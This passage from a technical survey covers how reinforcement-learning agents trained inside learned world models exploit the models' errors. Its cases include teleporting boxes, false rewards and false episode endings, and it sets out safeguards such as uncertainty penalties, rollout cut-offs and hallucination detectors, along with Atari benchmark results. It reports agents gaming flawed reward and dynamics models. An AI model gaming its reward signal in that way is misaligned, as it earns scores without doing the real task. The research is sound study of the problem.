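Scores in the model were highest at the temperature where the agents played worst in the real game, so they would have been a poor guide to the right temperature. Although the policy learned entirely from fixed recordings, finding the best of the five temperatures required tests in the real game.

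### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Since a model that overrates every policy equally does no harm, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by rankings. Let J(π) be a policy's return in the real game and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that on any large enough set of policies, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the game does, or all the policies earn the same return in either the game or the model. A set is large enough if it contains at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's.

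A policy with two dials illustrates the main step of the proof. Dial A sets how often the player jumps at a ledge, and dial B sets how often the player shoots at an enemy. In the real game, turning A up one small notch adds 3 points to the return, and turning B up one notch adds 1. In the model, A also adds 3 points but B adds 2, so the model correctly predicts that turning up either dial helps. If A goes down one notch and B goes up two, the return in the model rises by 1 point (−3 + 4), but the return in the real game falls by 1 point (−3 + 2).

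Such a combination exists whenever the slopes in the model are not proportional to those in the game. If they are proportional but point in opposite directions, any step uphill in the model goes downhill in the game. In the only remaining case, the slopes point the same way at every policy in some region, and the paper shows that the model then ranks *all* policies correctly. This follows because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and agreement between such functions in a small region extends to all other policies.

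The theorem still holds when the policies are limited to those whose return is within some small distance of the best possible, or to those that almost always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets leave room to vary the action probabilities.

A model's errors matter much less when it is used only to compare a few finished policies. If the policies' real returns are all at least 10 points apart and the model's estimate of each return is off by less than 5, the estimates will rank the policies correctly. So a model may be good enough to choose among ten saved policies and still be exploitable by a policy that trains inside it.

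### The safe horizon

The theorem allows arbitrarily small reversals, but losing a thousandth of a point wouldn't matter. The paper therefore calls a model *ε-exploitable* if some policy scores more than ε higher than another in the game but more than ε lower in the model. It then derives conditions that rule this out.

The answer depends on the model's worst error, δ. For any state and action, take the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If an enemy goes left or right with equal probability and the model gives odds of 60 to 40, that share is 0.1. δ is the largest such share over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

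H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The proof starts from a version of the simulation lemma, which limits the difference between any policy's return in the model and its return in the game. For a reversal larger than ε, two of these differences must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. If the lemma limits every difference to at most ε, no such reversal can occur.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives ½ · (2 + √400) = 11 steps. For Dreamer 3's effective horizon of about 333 steps and the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.000009, or one wrong step in about 110,000, even in the state where the model is least accurate. One point is a much smaller part of the possible return over 333 steps than over 11, so the comparison is a little unfair. But even if the developer accepts reversals of up to 10% of the maximum return, δ has to be about 0.0003.

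A simple game shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. The player stands on a ledge and earns 1 point per step. One button is safe, and the other drops the player with probability δ into an inescapable pit where it earns nothing. The model swaps the two buttons. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11 steps, the safe button is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so an agent that trusts the model loses 1 point. With a horizon of 333 steps, the values are 333 and about 77, so the agent loses more than three quarters of its return from the same 1% error.

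### What the worst case leaves open

In the ledge game, the model is wrong in the one place where the player spends all the time that counts, and in the most harmful direction. Most errors are less damaging. The paper also examines small examples with three states and a maximum return of 10, in which policies differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. A search through random models found two exploitable ones, with largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35 points. The formula could rule out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. Both models were also very poor, with δ of 0.81 and 0.64.

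The formula is hard to apply to a video game. Like the errors in the bound by Timor and colleagues, δ is a worst case over all states and actions, so it can't be measured from fixed recordings. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, each fully visible to the agent.

There is also a technical gap for neural networks. A game can have more states than a policy network has parameters, and such a network can't vary its action probabilities independently in every state, so its possible policies may not form a "large enough" set. This gap probably gives little reassurance, because the dial argument works just as well on the network's parameters, unless the slopes happen to align.

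Most importantly, the theorem proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. It doesn't prove that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the final policy will be bad. The VizDoom model at τ = 1.15 was almost certainly exploitable in the formal sense, since it couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, yet the agent trained in it played the real game well.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) gives a milder example from a planner. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the model's predicted returns were close to the real ones across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

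### Repairing the model with new play

Exploitation is easy to see when it involves physical objects. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. They first recorded 16.5 hours of varied movement on the real robot and trained a video world model on the recordings. They then trained the policy entirely inside that model.

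The policy found at least two ways to exploit the model's mistakes. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. A person watching the generated video would notice both errors immediately, but the policy got its reward from a network that scored single frames by whether they looked like part of a successful attempt. A frame of a box in a raised hand looks like part of a successful attempt regardless of how the box got there.

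Amigo and colleagues used these failures to improve the model. They ran the policies that exploited them on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added the recordings to the training data. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of new recordings, the model no longer produced either effect. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, and a policy that copied human demonstrations did so in 7 of 10, practically a tie. Amigo and colleagues give no real-robot score for a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so the benefit of the repair is unmeasured. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts after training in the same world model, so a repaired model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

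The method works because a cheating policy quickly reaches the states where the model is wrong in its favour, which is where new recordings are most useful. But the method requires online data collection, so a developer with only a fixed dataset could see the box teleport and have no recordings to correct the model with.

Updating the model with new data may not prevent exploitation either. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to play a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in the model, which kept learning from the policy's latest real games. In two training runs, real wins repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates.

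No measure taken inside the model revealed these collapses. During one of them, the reward in the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and the other internal measures were no more useful. Real kills and deaths, by contrast, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins. The policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too many experience points for safe activities and the reward penalized dying, so avoiding danger looked like good play. A penalty that kept the policy close to an earlier one prevented the collapse.

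Fresh recordings of the policy's games improved the model. On these games, a model trained only on older data predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there were, although it had been accurate on its training data. Training it on the policy's games reduced the ratio to 1.16. Kieto then froze both models and used the same recipe to train policies in each. Policies from the updated model won 58% of 600 real games, compared with 49% for those from the older model.

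### Dynamics, reward and episode end as targets

The teleporting box and the vanishing fireballs are errors in the *dynamics*, the model's prediction of what happens next. To exploit one, the policy has to learn which actions trigger it. The reward network can assign the correct reward to the resulting state even though the real game would never have produced that state.

An agent can exploit an error in the *reward* even when the model predicts no impossible events, as in the earlier example of the corner where the model gives a reward of 0.1 per step. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), which trains Atari agents on fixed recordings, treats a false reward as far more dangerous than a missed one. It therefore selects the reward predictor with the highest *precision*, the share of predicted rewards that are real.

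The less accurate of two reward predictors can be the better choice for training an agent. Suppose 1% of frames contain a coin. One predictor detects 95% of the coins but also predicts a reward in one of every 1,000 empty frames, so it is wrong about 0.15% of the time. Another detects 80% of the coins and never predicts a reward in an empty frame, so it is wrong 0.2% of the time. The first has the lower error rate, but an agent that can return to one of those falsely rewarded frames can collect imaginary coins forever. The second only makes coins seem a little less valuable. Missed rewards become a serious problem if the predictor always misses the same kind, because the agent then has no reason to look for it.

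The third target is the model's prediction of when an episode ends. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a predictor for this to an early Dreamer agent so that the agent doesn't pursue rewards beyond the end of the game. But a predictor can still leave errors for the agent to exploit. In Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom model, the player died only if the predicted probability of death was above 50%, a rule they found more stable than sampling. If five frames in a row each carried a 40% risk of death, a real player would survive all five about 8% of the time, while a player in the model would always survive.

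The rewards determine which mistakes about endings the agent learns to exploit. In a game that rewards staying alive, such as Take Cover, the agent can exploit missed deaths. The Atari paper also selects its ending predictor for precision, to avoid ending imagined games too early, but a predictor that rarely raises a false alarm may miss real endings. In a maze where the player loses a point per step until it gets out, the agent can exploit false endings instead. If the model wrongly ends the game when the player touches a certain wall, the agent will learn to run into that wall.

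An agent can even exploit the point where a rollout stops. If every rollout lasts exactly 15 steps, an agent with a memory can learn to count the steps and take a risk on the last one, when any bad consequences would only appear on step 16. The critic's estimate should account for those consequences, but it may be wrong. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) draws the length of each rollout at random, partly so that its agent can't exploit a fixed ending.

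## Keeping the agent where the model is reliable

A developer who can't correct a world model with data from new play can instead try to keep the agent away from situations where the model is likely to be wrong. The best-known methods date from 2020 and 2021. Later research suggests that some of them work for a different reason than their inventors gave.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

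To keep the agent away from a model's errors, a program first has to guess where they are. The usual tool is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Where recordings are plentiful, the networks learn nearly the same predictions. Elsewhere the data don't tie them down, so their predictions tend to differ. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, take the largest gap between any two networks' predictions f for a state s and action a:

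disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If four networks predict that the player will be at pixels 50, 51, 50 and 52 after a jump, the disagreement is 2, but if they predict 50, 80, 20 and 65, it is 60.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can distinguish what the model hasn't learned from what is random in the game. When an enemy steps 3 pixels left or right at random, well-trained networks all predict the same odds, so they agree even though the step is unpredictable. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a different measure, the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. For this enemy it would be 3 pixels even if the model were perfect, so an agent that avoids uncertainty would also avoid the enemy.

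The evidence on how well these measures work is mixed. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained an ensemble of five networks on the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and found that their disagreement rose closely in line with the real prediction error as rollouts got longer. But *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found that MOPO's measure, the predicted standard deviation, predicted the model's error poorly on two tasks that required new behaviour. It didn't test disagreement, which might have done better.

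Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors, because networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. For example, if no recorded player had the key to a locked door, all the networks may predict that the door never opens.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

MOPO trains the agent on short branched rollouts, as MBPO does, but lowers the reward wherever the uncertainty u is high:

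penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Suppose the agent can follow a path that appears in many recordings or jump over a gap that few recorded players tried. The model predicts 6 points for the path, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 9 points for the jump, with an uncertainty of 4. Without a penalty, the agent jumps. With λ = 1, the full uncertainty is subtracted from each prediction, so the path is worth 5.5 and the jump 5, and the agent takes the path. This avoids a loss if the jump really ends in a pit, but if the model's predictions were right, the agent scores 3 points less than it could have.

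Yu, Thomas and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its return in the real environment. The policy π̂ that scores highest in the penalised model then satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π,

where J is the real return and U(π) is the discounted uncertainty that π accumulates in the model. The recorded players' own policy should have a small U, so the agent should do at least about as well as they did. It can do better if a better policy exists that also stays where the model is accurate.

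As with the earlier bounds, nobody can compute such a u from recordings alone, and the proof requires a very large λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a 1% error in the model's probabilities would cancel almost all the reward from even the best step. Developers therefore set λ by hand.

Li, Krause and Hutter found that the result is sensitive to λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, their policies exploited the model, earning high rewards in it, but under the real dynamics the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ = 1, it walked well. With λ at 2 or above, it mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. As with the temperature in the VizDoom experiment, the right value is hard to find without tests in the real environment.

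Even at the right setting, the penalty didn't solve everything. Li, Krause and Hutter also trained a walking policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot. They report that the penalty alone did not make learning from them fully stable, and they recommend adding simulated data that show when the robot's feet and knees touch something.

MOPO's own results range from very good to worse than copying the recorded actions. On recordings of a Half Cheetah running, relabelled to reward jumping, it earned 4,017 points, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the same method without a penalty. But on a Hopper dataset that was half expert play, MOPO scored 23.7 out of roughly 100, while behavioural cloning scored 111.9. On a later version of those recordings, MOPO scored 81.6 and cloning 53.9, so the dataset and tuning may explain the earlier failure as much as the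 method does.

### Ending rollouts in unknown territory

MOReL replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. If the disagreement for a state and action exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards in HALT add up to −100 points.

The two methods differ most when a short unfamiliar stretch leads to a familiar place. Suppose three poorly recorded steps lead to a well-recorded room with 20 coins, each worth one point. If MOPO subtracts 4 points for each of those steps, an agent trained with it will still go to the room, because it gains 8 points overall. An agent trained with MOReL will never reach the room, because the first uncertain step ends the rollout.

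Kidambi and colleagues bound how much the cut-off can cost. Apart from errors inside the known region, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most

2R_max / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ],

where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters unknown territory. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 181 points if that happens after 10 steps and 1.3 points if it happens after 500. Gaps in the recordings therefore do much more harm near the start of a game. They also prove that, in the worst case, *no* method that learns only from the recordings can avoid a loss of this kind, so some of it comes from the data and not from the cut-off.

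In experiments on four simulated robots, training without the cut-off at first worked about as well as earlier offline methods, but after a few hundred updates the policy's real return dropped quickly on three of the four. With the cut-off, learning was stable, and the return in the model never rose far above the real one. A developer who can't test in the real game therefore at least has a score that isn't wildly optimistic.

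*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in flagged regions and shows that this is equivalent to a MOReL-style cut-off, except that the reward afterwards is 0 rather than strongly negative. In a maze where the agent loses a point with every step, it could exploit this ending, like any other false ending, to avoid losing more points.

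### Lowering values on generated states

COMBO needs no measure of uncertainty. It changes the critic, which here estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The critic's loss is

β · (average Q on generated data − average Q on recorded data) + ½ · (usual squared error).

The first part pushes values down on what the model generates and up on what the recordings contain. Yu, Kumar and colleagues show that in a small game with a table of values, each update shifts a value by

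−β · (ρ − d) / m,

where ρ, d and m are the shares of that state and action in the generated data, the recordings and the training mix. Suppose the mix is half generated and half recorded, and β = 1. If a move makes up 2% of the generated data and never occurs in the recordings, m is 1%, and each update pushes its value down by 2 points. If the move is equally common in both, its value doesn't change.

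On the jumping task, COMBO earned 5,309 points, against MOPO's 4,017 and MOReL's 3,229. In another task, a robot arm had to close a door after learning from recordings that rewarded opening it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%.

COMBO includes a rule for choosing settings such as β without running the agent in the real environment. The developer trains with several settings and keeps the one that gives the lowest values on generated data relative to recorded data. This guards against overestimated values but could favour a setting that is too cautious. COMBO's main weakness is that it lowers the value of unfamiliar moves even when the model predicts their outcomes perfectly.

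### Staying close to the recorded players

A simpler safeguard ignores the model's accuracy and penalises the policy for acting differently from the recorded players. BRAC, an offline method without a world model that Yu, Thomas and colleagues compared with MOPO, subtracts a term such as

β · KL(π ‖ π_recorded)

from the values, where KL now compares the policy's action probabilities with the recorded ones. If recorded players jump 1% of the time at a certain spot and run otherwise, a policy that jumps 2% of the time has a KL of about 0.004. One that jumps half the time has a KL of 1.6. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty in imagination training to keep its policy near a clone of the recorded play.

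How well this works depends on whose play was recorded. With data from a single partly trained policy for a two-legged walker, BRAC scored 81.3 and MOPO 17.8. With data from a whole training run, which mixes bad play with better play, BRAC scored 0.8 and MOPO 39.0. On the jumping task, the better of two BRAC versions earned 1,070 points, less than the best recorded episode. Staying close to the recorded players helps when they are competent, but it hinders the agent when it must do something they never did.

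### Detecting bad rollouts

Another approach is to inspect what the model has generated and give less weight to anything that looks wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, do this for robots that learn from generated video. They run recorded actions through the world model, compare the results with the real video on four measures of picture quality, depth and motion, and combine these into a hallucination score between 0 and 1. A second network learns to predict the score, H, from eight generated frames and the actions, so that it can also judge rollouts with no real video to compare against. The method then reduces the reward:

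new reward = (1 − αH) · R

For H = 0.6, the agent keeps 82% of the reward if α is 0.3 and 40% if α is 1. Scaling down the reward preserves some of the useful experience that would be lost by discarding an imperfect clip. The formula suits tasks that reward success, but it would backfire in a game with negative rewards, because a hallucinated death would lower the agent's reward less than a realistic one.

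In simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 63.7% of the time, against 60.9% for WoVR, another method that trains robots in generated video. That margin is hard to interpret because Chen, Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks and left out the part of WoVR that keeps updating the world model. On a real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

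*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) detects hallucinations without comparing predictions with real outcomes. It adds noise to compressed versions of real next states and trains a network to output a vector pointing from the noisy state back towards a valid one. When the network is given a world model's prediction, a long vector, and so a high score, means that the prediction is far from any state that could follow the current one. In two navigation environments, hallucinated predictions scored higher than correct ones in up to 80% of pairs.

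The detector's input includes the current and next states but not the action. It can therefore detect a wall dissolving, but not a mistake such as the model generating a normal step to the right when the player presses left. MEND can also move suspicious parts of a prediction towards a valid state, but this can't fix errors that lead from one valid state to another.

Even a fairly good detector needs other safeguards alongside it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated states are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of them but also 20% of the good ones. The share of wrong states falls from 5% to 1.3%, but 190 good states are lost. Model exploitation can then raise that share again.

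### Failure in a perfect model

All these methods assume that the main danger is the model's inaccuracy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by replacing the learned model with the environment's true dynamics and changing nothing else. With no model error, every uncertainty penalty is zero. The agents should have done at least as well as before, but most did far worse. The table shows some of the results for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, the paper's proposed remedy.

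| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, partly trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, half expert play | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Short rollouts are the cause. For example, suppose the recordings cover squares 1 to 5 of a corridor and each rollout lasts three steps. The agent can reach squares 6 and 7 with steps to spare, so it tries actions there and the critic learns what they lead to. It can reach square 8 only on the last step. The critic uses its estimate for square 8 to update its estimate for square 7, but no rollout continues from square 8, so nothing corrects the estimate for square 8. Sims and colleagues call states like square 8 *edge-of-reach*.

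Suppose square 8 is really worth 0, but the untrained critic estimates its value at 50. With γ = 0.9, the estimates for squares 7, 6 and 5 become 45, about 40 and about 36, so the agent heads for square 8. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for square 7 can also raise the estimate for square 8, which raises the estimate for square 7 again. More rollouts of the same length only repeat the error.

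Two findings support this explanation. On the walker, the critic's values exploded even though the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. False rewards would have to be around 100 million to explain such values. In a simple two-dimensional environment with the true dynamics, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of all states, was enough for the agent to learn the task.

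This changes the usual account of why penalties work. Uncertainty tends to be higher far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. A penalty for uncertainty therefore keeps the agent away from badly estimated values, even if its inventors meant it to guard against badly predicted states. Sims and colleagues argue that this unintended effect explains most of the benefit on the standard robot benchmark, where learned models are already very accurate. If they are right, a more accurate world model could make an agent worse, because the penalty shrinks as the networks' predictions converge.

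I don't think this makes model exploitation a minor problem in general. The VizDoom agent that stopped monsters from firing had no critic, so edge-of-reach states can't explain its behaviour. The four-legged robot earned high rewards in the model when its penalty was too small, but the edge-of-reach problem inflates values, not rewards. Sims and colleagues also accept that the two problems may occur together outside their benchmark.

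RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. If three critics value square 8 at 50, 12 and −3, the update uses −3. The critics nearly agree on states the agent visits often, so taking the lowest makes little difference there. This protection remains when the model improves, but it doesn't guard against false predictions that all the critics have learned from.

Longer rollouts also help, because they reduce the weight of the critic's final estimate. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* therefore uses the ensemble's disagreement only to decide where to stop a rollout, not to penalize the reward. Its rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, while versions with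 short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

### What caution costs

The same paper uses two slot machines to show the downside of caution. The recordings contain only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays that machine, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. Over 100 plays, it would then win about 50 times instead of about 90.

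The paper's alternative is to train an agent with a memory on many plausible versions of the second machine, some better than the first and some worse. In the real test, the agent tries the second machine briefly and then stays with whichever pays more, so it loses a little if the second machine is bad and gains a lot if it is good. On more realistic tasks, this approach did best with low-quality recordings, where copying the recorded players doesn't help much.

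Experimenting during the test is reasonable when a mistake wastes only one play of a slot machine. In a game where opening an unfamiliar door kills the agent instantly, the agent may not get another try, so a penalty that stops it from opening the door could be worthwhile even if it misses treasure as a result. The right amount of caution depends on how good the recorded players were and how much harm mistakes do, and the recordings may contain little evidence of that harm.

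### Broader recordings as a safeguard

A developer who can influence how the recordings are made can also make them cover more of the game. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, using Dreamer 3 on 31 tasks, mostly robot control along with some simplified Atari-style games. One agent, Active, learned by playing. A second, Passive, learned offline from everything Active had recorded. A third, Tandem, received the same training data as Active in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights.

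Both offline agents, Passive and Tandem, generally did worse than Active. In a simple maze, only Active reached the goal. Places along its final route appeared in Active's recordings a median of 650 times, compared with 55 for Passive's route and 37 for Tandem's. Training on these recordings corrected Active's mistakes, but not the different ones that Passive and Tandem made.

In a further experiment, Chen, Shi and colleagues gave Tandem an exact copy of Active's world model at every training step. Tandem still did worse than Active, slightly on some tasks and considerably on others. A world model that is good enough for one agent may therefore be inadequate for another learning the same task, which makes it hard to certify a model for use with every agent.

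Chen, Shi and colleagues treated the second half of Active's recordings as expert data. Agents trained only on that half did worse than agents trained on the full set, which included early blunders. Expert play rarely shows what happens after a bad move, which an imperfect agent needs to learn.

More exploratory recordings helped. To make them, the playing agent earned a bonus for reaching states where an ensemble disagreed:

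reward = w_task · r_task + w_expl · r_disagreement

MOPO and MOReL steer the agent away from uncertainty during offline training, whereas here the agent seeks it out during recording, when it can still observe what happens in the real environment. Exploration alone wasn't ideal, because on hard tasks much of the data was irrelevant to the goal. On a difficult running task, weighting the task reward and the exploration bonus equally worked better than pure exploration or no bonus, especially for the offline agent.

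Passive recovered Active's performance when it could regularly add its own new play, up to 10% of the data. A more selective version added play only when the world model's error on the agent's latest episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. It needed an average of 5.67% new data across the 31 tasks.

Both versions count as online data collection. The second used more real play than the 5.67%, because it also ran four episodes in the real environment every 5,000 steps to check the agent, or 800 episodes over a million steps. Chen, Shi and colleagues leave open how to detect the same problem without any real play.

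## Evidence from Atari

The games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, have become the standard test for agents that learn inside a world model. They are simple by today's standards but require different skills, from quick reactions to navigating mazes. Most of the evidence comes from agents that kept playing the real game while they learned, and much less comes from agents that learned from fixed recordings.

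### The two-hour test

The usual benchmark is *Atari 100k*, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019. Cohen and colleagues call it the gold standard for agents that learn from little data. In each of its 26 games, an agent may take 100,000 actions before its final test. The emulator repeats every action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Agents without this limit usually take 50 million actions per game, 500 times as many.

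One game hands out single points and another tens of thousands, so researchers convert the scores to a common scale:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are normalized so that a random player gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists the fixed reference scores for all 26 games. In Breakout, for example, the random player scores 1.7 points and the human scores 30.5. DIAMOND's agent averages 132.5, so its normalized score is (132.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 4.5.

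A few games can distort the average over all 26. In Boxing, the human beats random play by only 12 points, so DIAMOND's 86.9 points become a normalized score of 7.2. That adds as much to the mean as human-level play in seven other games would. Boxing, Krull and Breakout account for almost half of DIAMOND's mean of 1.46, while its median is only 0.37. Many papers therefore also report the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results.

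The 100,000 actions are a budget for online data collection, not a fixed dataset. DIAMOND repeatedly has its agent play the real game, trains the world model on everything recorded so far, and trains the agent in the updated model. A high score on Atari 100k therefore shows that generated states can train a good policy as long as fresh play keeps correcting the world model. It doesn't show that the agent could have learned from two hours of someone else's recorded play. Experiments with Dreamer 3 by Chen, Shi and colleagues suggest that it would usually have done worse.

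Atari games are also easier for world models to predict than many other games. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that they are all deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always lead to the same result. A model that sees only a few frames still can't predict everything, because the screen doesn't show the game's whole memory, but it never has to deal with true randomness.

### From SimPLe to DIAMOND

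Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with SimPLe, an agent that used PPO to train its policy inside a model that predicted video frames. The agent alternated between practising in the model and collecting more data from the real game. Its mean score was 0.33, and it beat the human in just one game, Crazy Climber. In Kangaroo it did no better than random play. Still, SimPLe showed that a policy could learn something useful about a real Atari game from generated video.

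*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) presented Dreamer 2, which was the first agent trained in imagination to reach human-level performance on Atari, according to Micheli and colleagues. It used 50 million actions per game, or about 39 days of uninterrupted play. The result showed that a policy trained on generated states could play well, though keeping the model accurate took a great deal of real play.

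Its successor, Dreamer 3, appeared in 2023 and was published in *Nature* in 2025. It uses the same settings for every game but trains a separate model for each. In the comparison by Alonso and colleagues, it reached a mean of 1.10 on Atari 100k and beat the human in nine games. IRIS, the token model from 2022, had a mean of 1.05 and beat or equalled the human in ten. The medians, calculated from the scores for each game, are further apart, at 0.56 for Dreamer 3 and 0.29 for IRIS, which did very well in some games and hardly learned others.

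DIAMOND raised the mean human-normalised score to 1.46 in 2024, the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely in a world model, and beat the human in 11 games. Each training run used two hours of real play and took 2.9 days on one graphics card. That much computation makes sense when real play is hard to collect, but in Atari it is easy to collect.

Other agents learned from two hours of play without training on generated rollouts. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the best results on Atari 100k at the time came from BBF, which learns directly from recorded steps without a world model, and EfficientZero, which uses its model to search before each move. Both use extra techniques that DIAMOND doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. Still, a high score on the benchmark isn't proof that an agent needed generated states.

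### Do sharper details make better players?

DIAMOND did particularly well in Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner, where small objects matter.

| Game | IRIS | DIAMOND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 | 8,503 |
| Breakout | 84 | 133 | 31 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 | 7,845 |

In Road Runner, the player collects blue dots, each only a few pixels wide, on the road. When Alonso and colleagues generated frames of the game with IRIS and DIAMOND, IRIS drew the dots inconsistently from one frame to the next. In Breakout, IRIS also changed the bricks and the displayed score incorrectly. DIAMOND made neither error, and it correctly added 7 points to the score when the ball broke a red brick.

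Alonso and colleagues conclude that DIAMOND's better world model is the likely cause of its better play, since the reinforcement-learning parts of the two agents are similar. They can also rule out greater computation as the cause, because DIAMOND runs its network three times per frame, compared with 16 transformer runs for IRIS, and it has fewer parameters and trains faster.

The comparison does not establish that the small details made the difference. Its frames came from models trained on 100,000 frames of expert play, while the agents learned in separate models trained on their own play, which was clumsy at first. Besides sharpness, the two designs differ in memory, which is 20 steps for IRIS and four frames for DIAMOND, and in how they predict rewards.

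The results in some of the other games are also hard to explain by image sharpness alone. DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS in 18 of the 26 games and lower in eight. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, IRIS scored 2,034 points and DIAMOND 288. In Battle Zone, IRIS scored 13,074 and DIAMOND 4,702.

A better test of the idea would change the sharpness and keep the rest of the agent the same. The closest is the rough check described earlier, in which DIAMOND's agents mostly did worse when trained with a single denoising step.

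### Simulus and the results of 2026

Cohen and colleagues later renamed their token model M3, and it is now better known as Simulus. Besides predicting all the tokens of a frame at once, it rewards the agent for seeking out what the model doesn't know. Four small networks each predict the probabilities of the next tokens, and the agent gets a bonus for their disagreement:

bonus = H(average of the four predictions) − average of the four H's

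H is the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads out. If all four networks predict a fair coin flip, both terms are ln 2 and the bonus is 0. If each predicts a different outcome with certainty, the first term is ln 4, the second is 0, and the bonus is about 1.4. The agent therefore gets a bonus only for going where the model still has something to learn, not for watching coin flips.

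Simulus gives its policy a bonus for reaching states where its world model is unreliable. The policy learns inside the model how to reach these states, then visits them in the real game and records new data. An offline agent with the same bonus would spend its time in the least reliable parts of the model without collecting new data. Part of what makes Simulus strong on Atari 100k would therefore be harmful with a fixed dataset.

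Cohen and colleagues report that Simulus was the first agent of its kind without planning to reach a human-level median on Atari 100k, and that it exceeded human level in 13 games. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, reran it with the official code and got a median of 0.74, still far above DIAMOND's, with 12 games above human level.

Peng and colleagues then built on it with EASimulus, which is also trained to predict *events*. For images, these are pixels that change more than they normally do. The training loss gives these pixels extra weight, so errors on a moving ball count for more than errors on a static background. The extra weight is switched off when too much of the screen changes at once, as when a new scene begins, because those changes are unpredictable.

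EASimulus has a mean of 1.82, compared with 1.61 for Simulus in the same set of experiments. About half of that gain comes from Breakout, where the score rose from 153 to 237. The number of games above human level stayed at 12, and the score fell in some games, including Road Runner.

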